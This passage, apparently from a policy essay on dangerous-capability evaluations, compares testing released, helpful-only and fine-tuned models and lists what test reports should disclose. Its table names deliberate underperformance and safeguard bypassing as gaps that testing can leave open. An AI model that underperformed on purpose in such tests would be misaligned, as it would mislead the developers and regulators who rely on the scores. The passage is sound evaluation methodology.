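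| What the developer tests | What a low result supports | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model | Ordinary customers probably can't get dangerous help from it now | What happens if someone bypasses the safeguards or fine-tunes the model | Lowest |
| A helpful-only model with good tools | Removing refusals probably doesn't reveal a dangerous ability | Skills that more training could add, and deliberate underperformance | Low, as one model can serve for many risks |
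| One task-specific variant | Builders weaker than the testers probably can't reach the threshold now | Better recipes, lucky runs and later methods | High, with new data and training for each task |
| Several task-specific variants, with the search disclosed | The low result doesn't depend on a single recipe, and outsiders can judge the search | Weaknesses that all the variants share, and later methods | Higher, especially if separate teams build them |
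| One task-specific variant with a safety margin and regular retesting | The stated builders probably won't reach the threshold before the next test | Whether the margin is large enough | High and recurring, with some false alarms |

For a closed model far below a threshold, testing a helpful-only version with a generous margin is probably enough. Training a task-specific variant would cost much more and might raise a very low score only slightly. As the model gets closer to the threshold, the variant becomes worth the expense, and the developer can retest as fine-tuning improves.

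A developer that plans to release the parameters should first build several variants, not just one, using substantially different data and methods. It should also leave a margin large enough to cover the improvements other people will make to the model over the following years. Retesting after release would still be useful, because it could warn hospitals, software companies or governments to prepare.

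Testing one task-specific variant is therefore a useful minimum for a model near a threshold, but a poor standard to apply to every model. A rule that required only "a fine-tuned model" would also let a developer train one on a few hundred unsuitable examples, get a low score and comply.

### What a test report should disclose

A developer that wants to release a model has little incentive to keep looking for a stronger variant after getting a low score. Readers need to know how hard it looked. Bengio and colleagues recommend that reports describe the system version, the test environment, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the results to real risks. For a test based on fine-tuning, the report should also include:

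- **Training runs:** how many the developer tried, including failures, what differed between them and why it stopped.
- **Data:** where the examples came from, how many there were, how the team checked them and which skills they did not cover.
- **Resources:** the computing power, staff time and expertise used, so that readers can compare the testers with the attackers they represent.
- **Spread of scores:** the results from different recipes and seeds, and from repeated tests of the same variant, as well as the best score.
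- **Selection and final testing:** which problems the team used to choose a variant and which it kept for the final score, with any overlap between them.
- **Threshold and margin:** the score that would have changed the decision, the allowance for later improvements and the date of the next test. The developer should fix these before it sees the results.

Some of this information could help an attacker, so a developer could reasonably withhold its most effective data and methods, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer can still publish the number of runs and the spread of scores, and share the full recipe confidentially with independent reviewers.

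*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* also suggests that a developer can show how good a secret scaffold is by running it on a public benchmark such as SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs, and comparing the result with those of well-known scaffolds. A developer could check its fine-tuning similarly by giving the team that trained the model for the dangerous task the same budget to train a variant for a harmless public test. If outsiders could easily beat that variant, they would have reason to doubt the team's low score on the dangerous task. A strong result would be less conclusive, because good training data is much easier to find for a public programming test than for biology or hacking.
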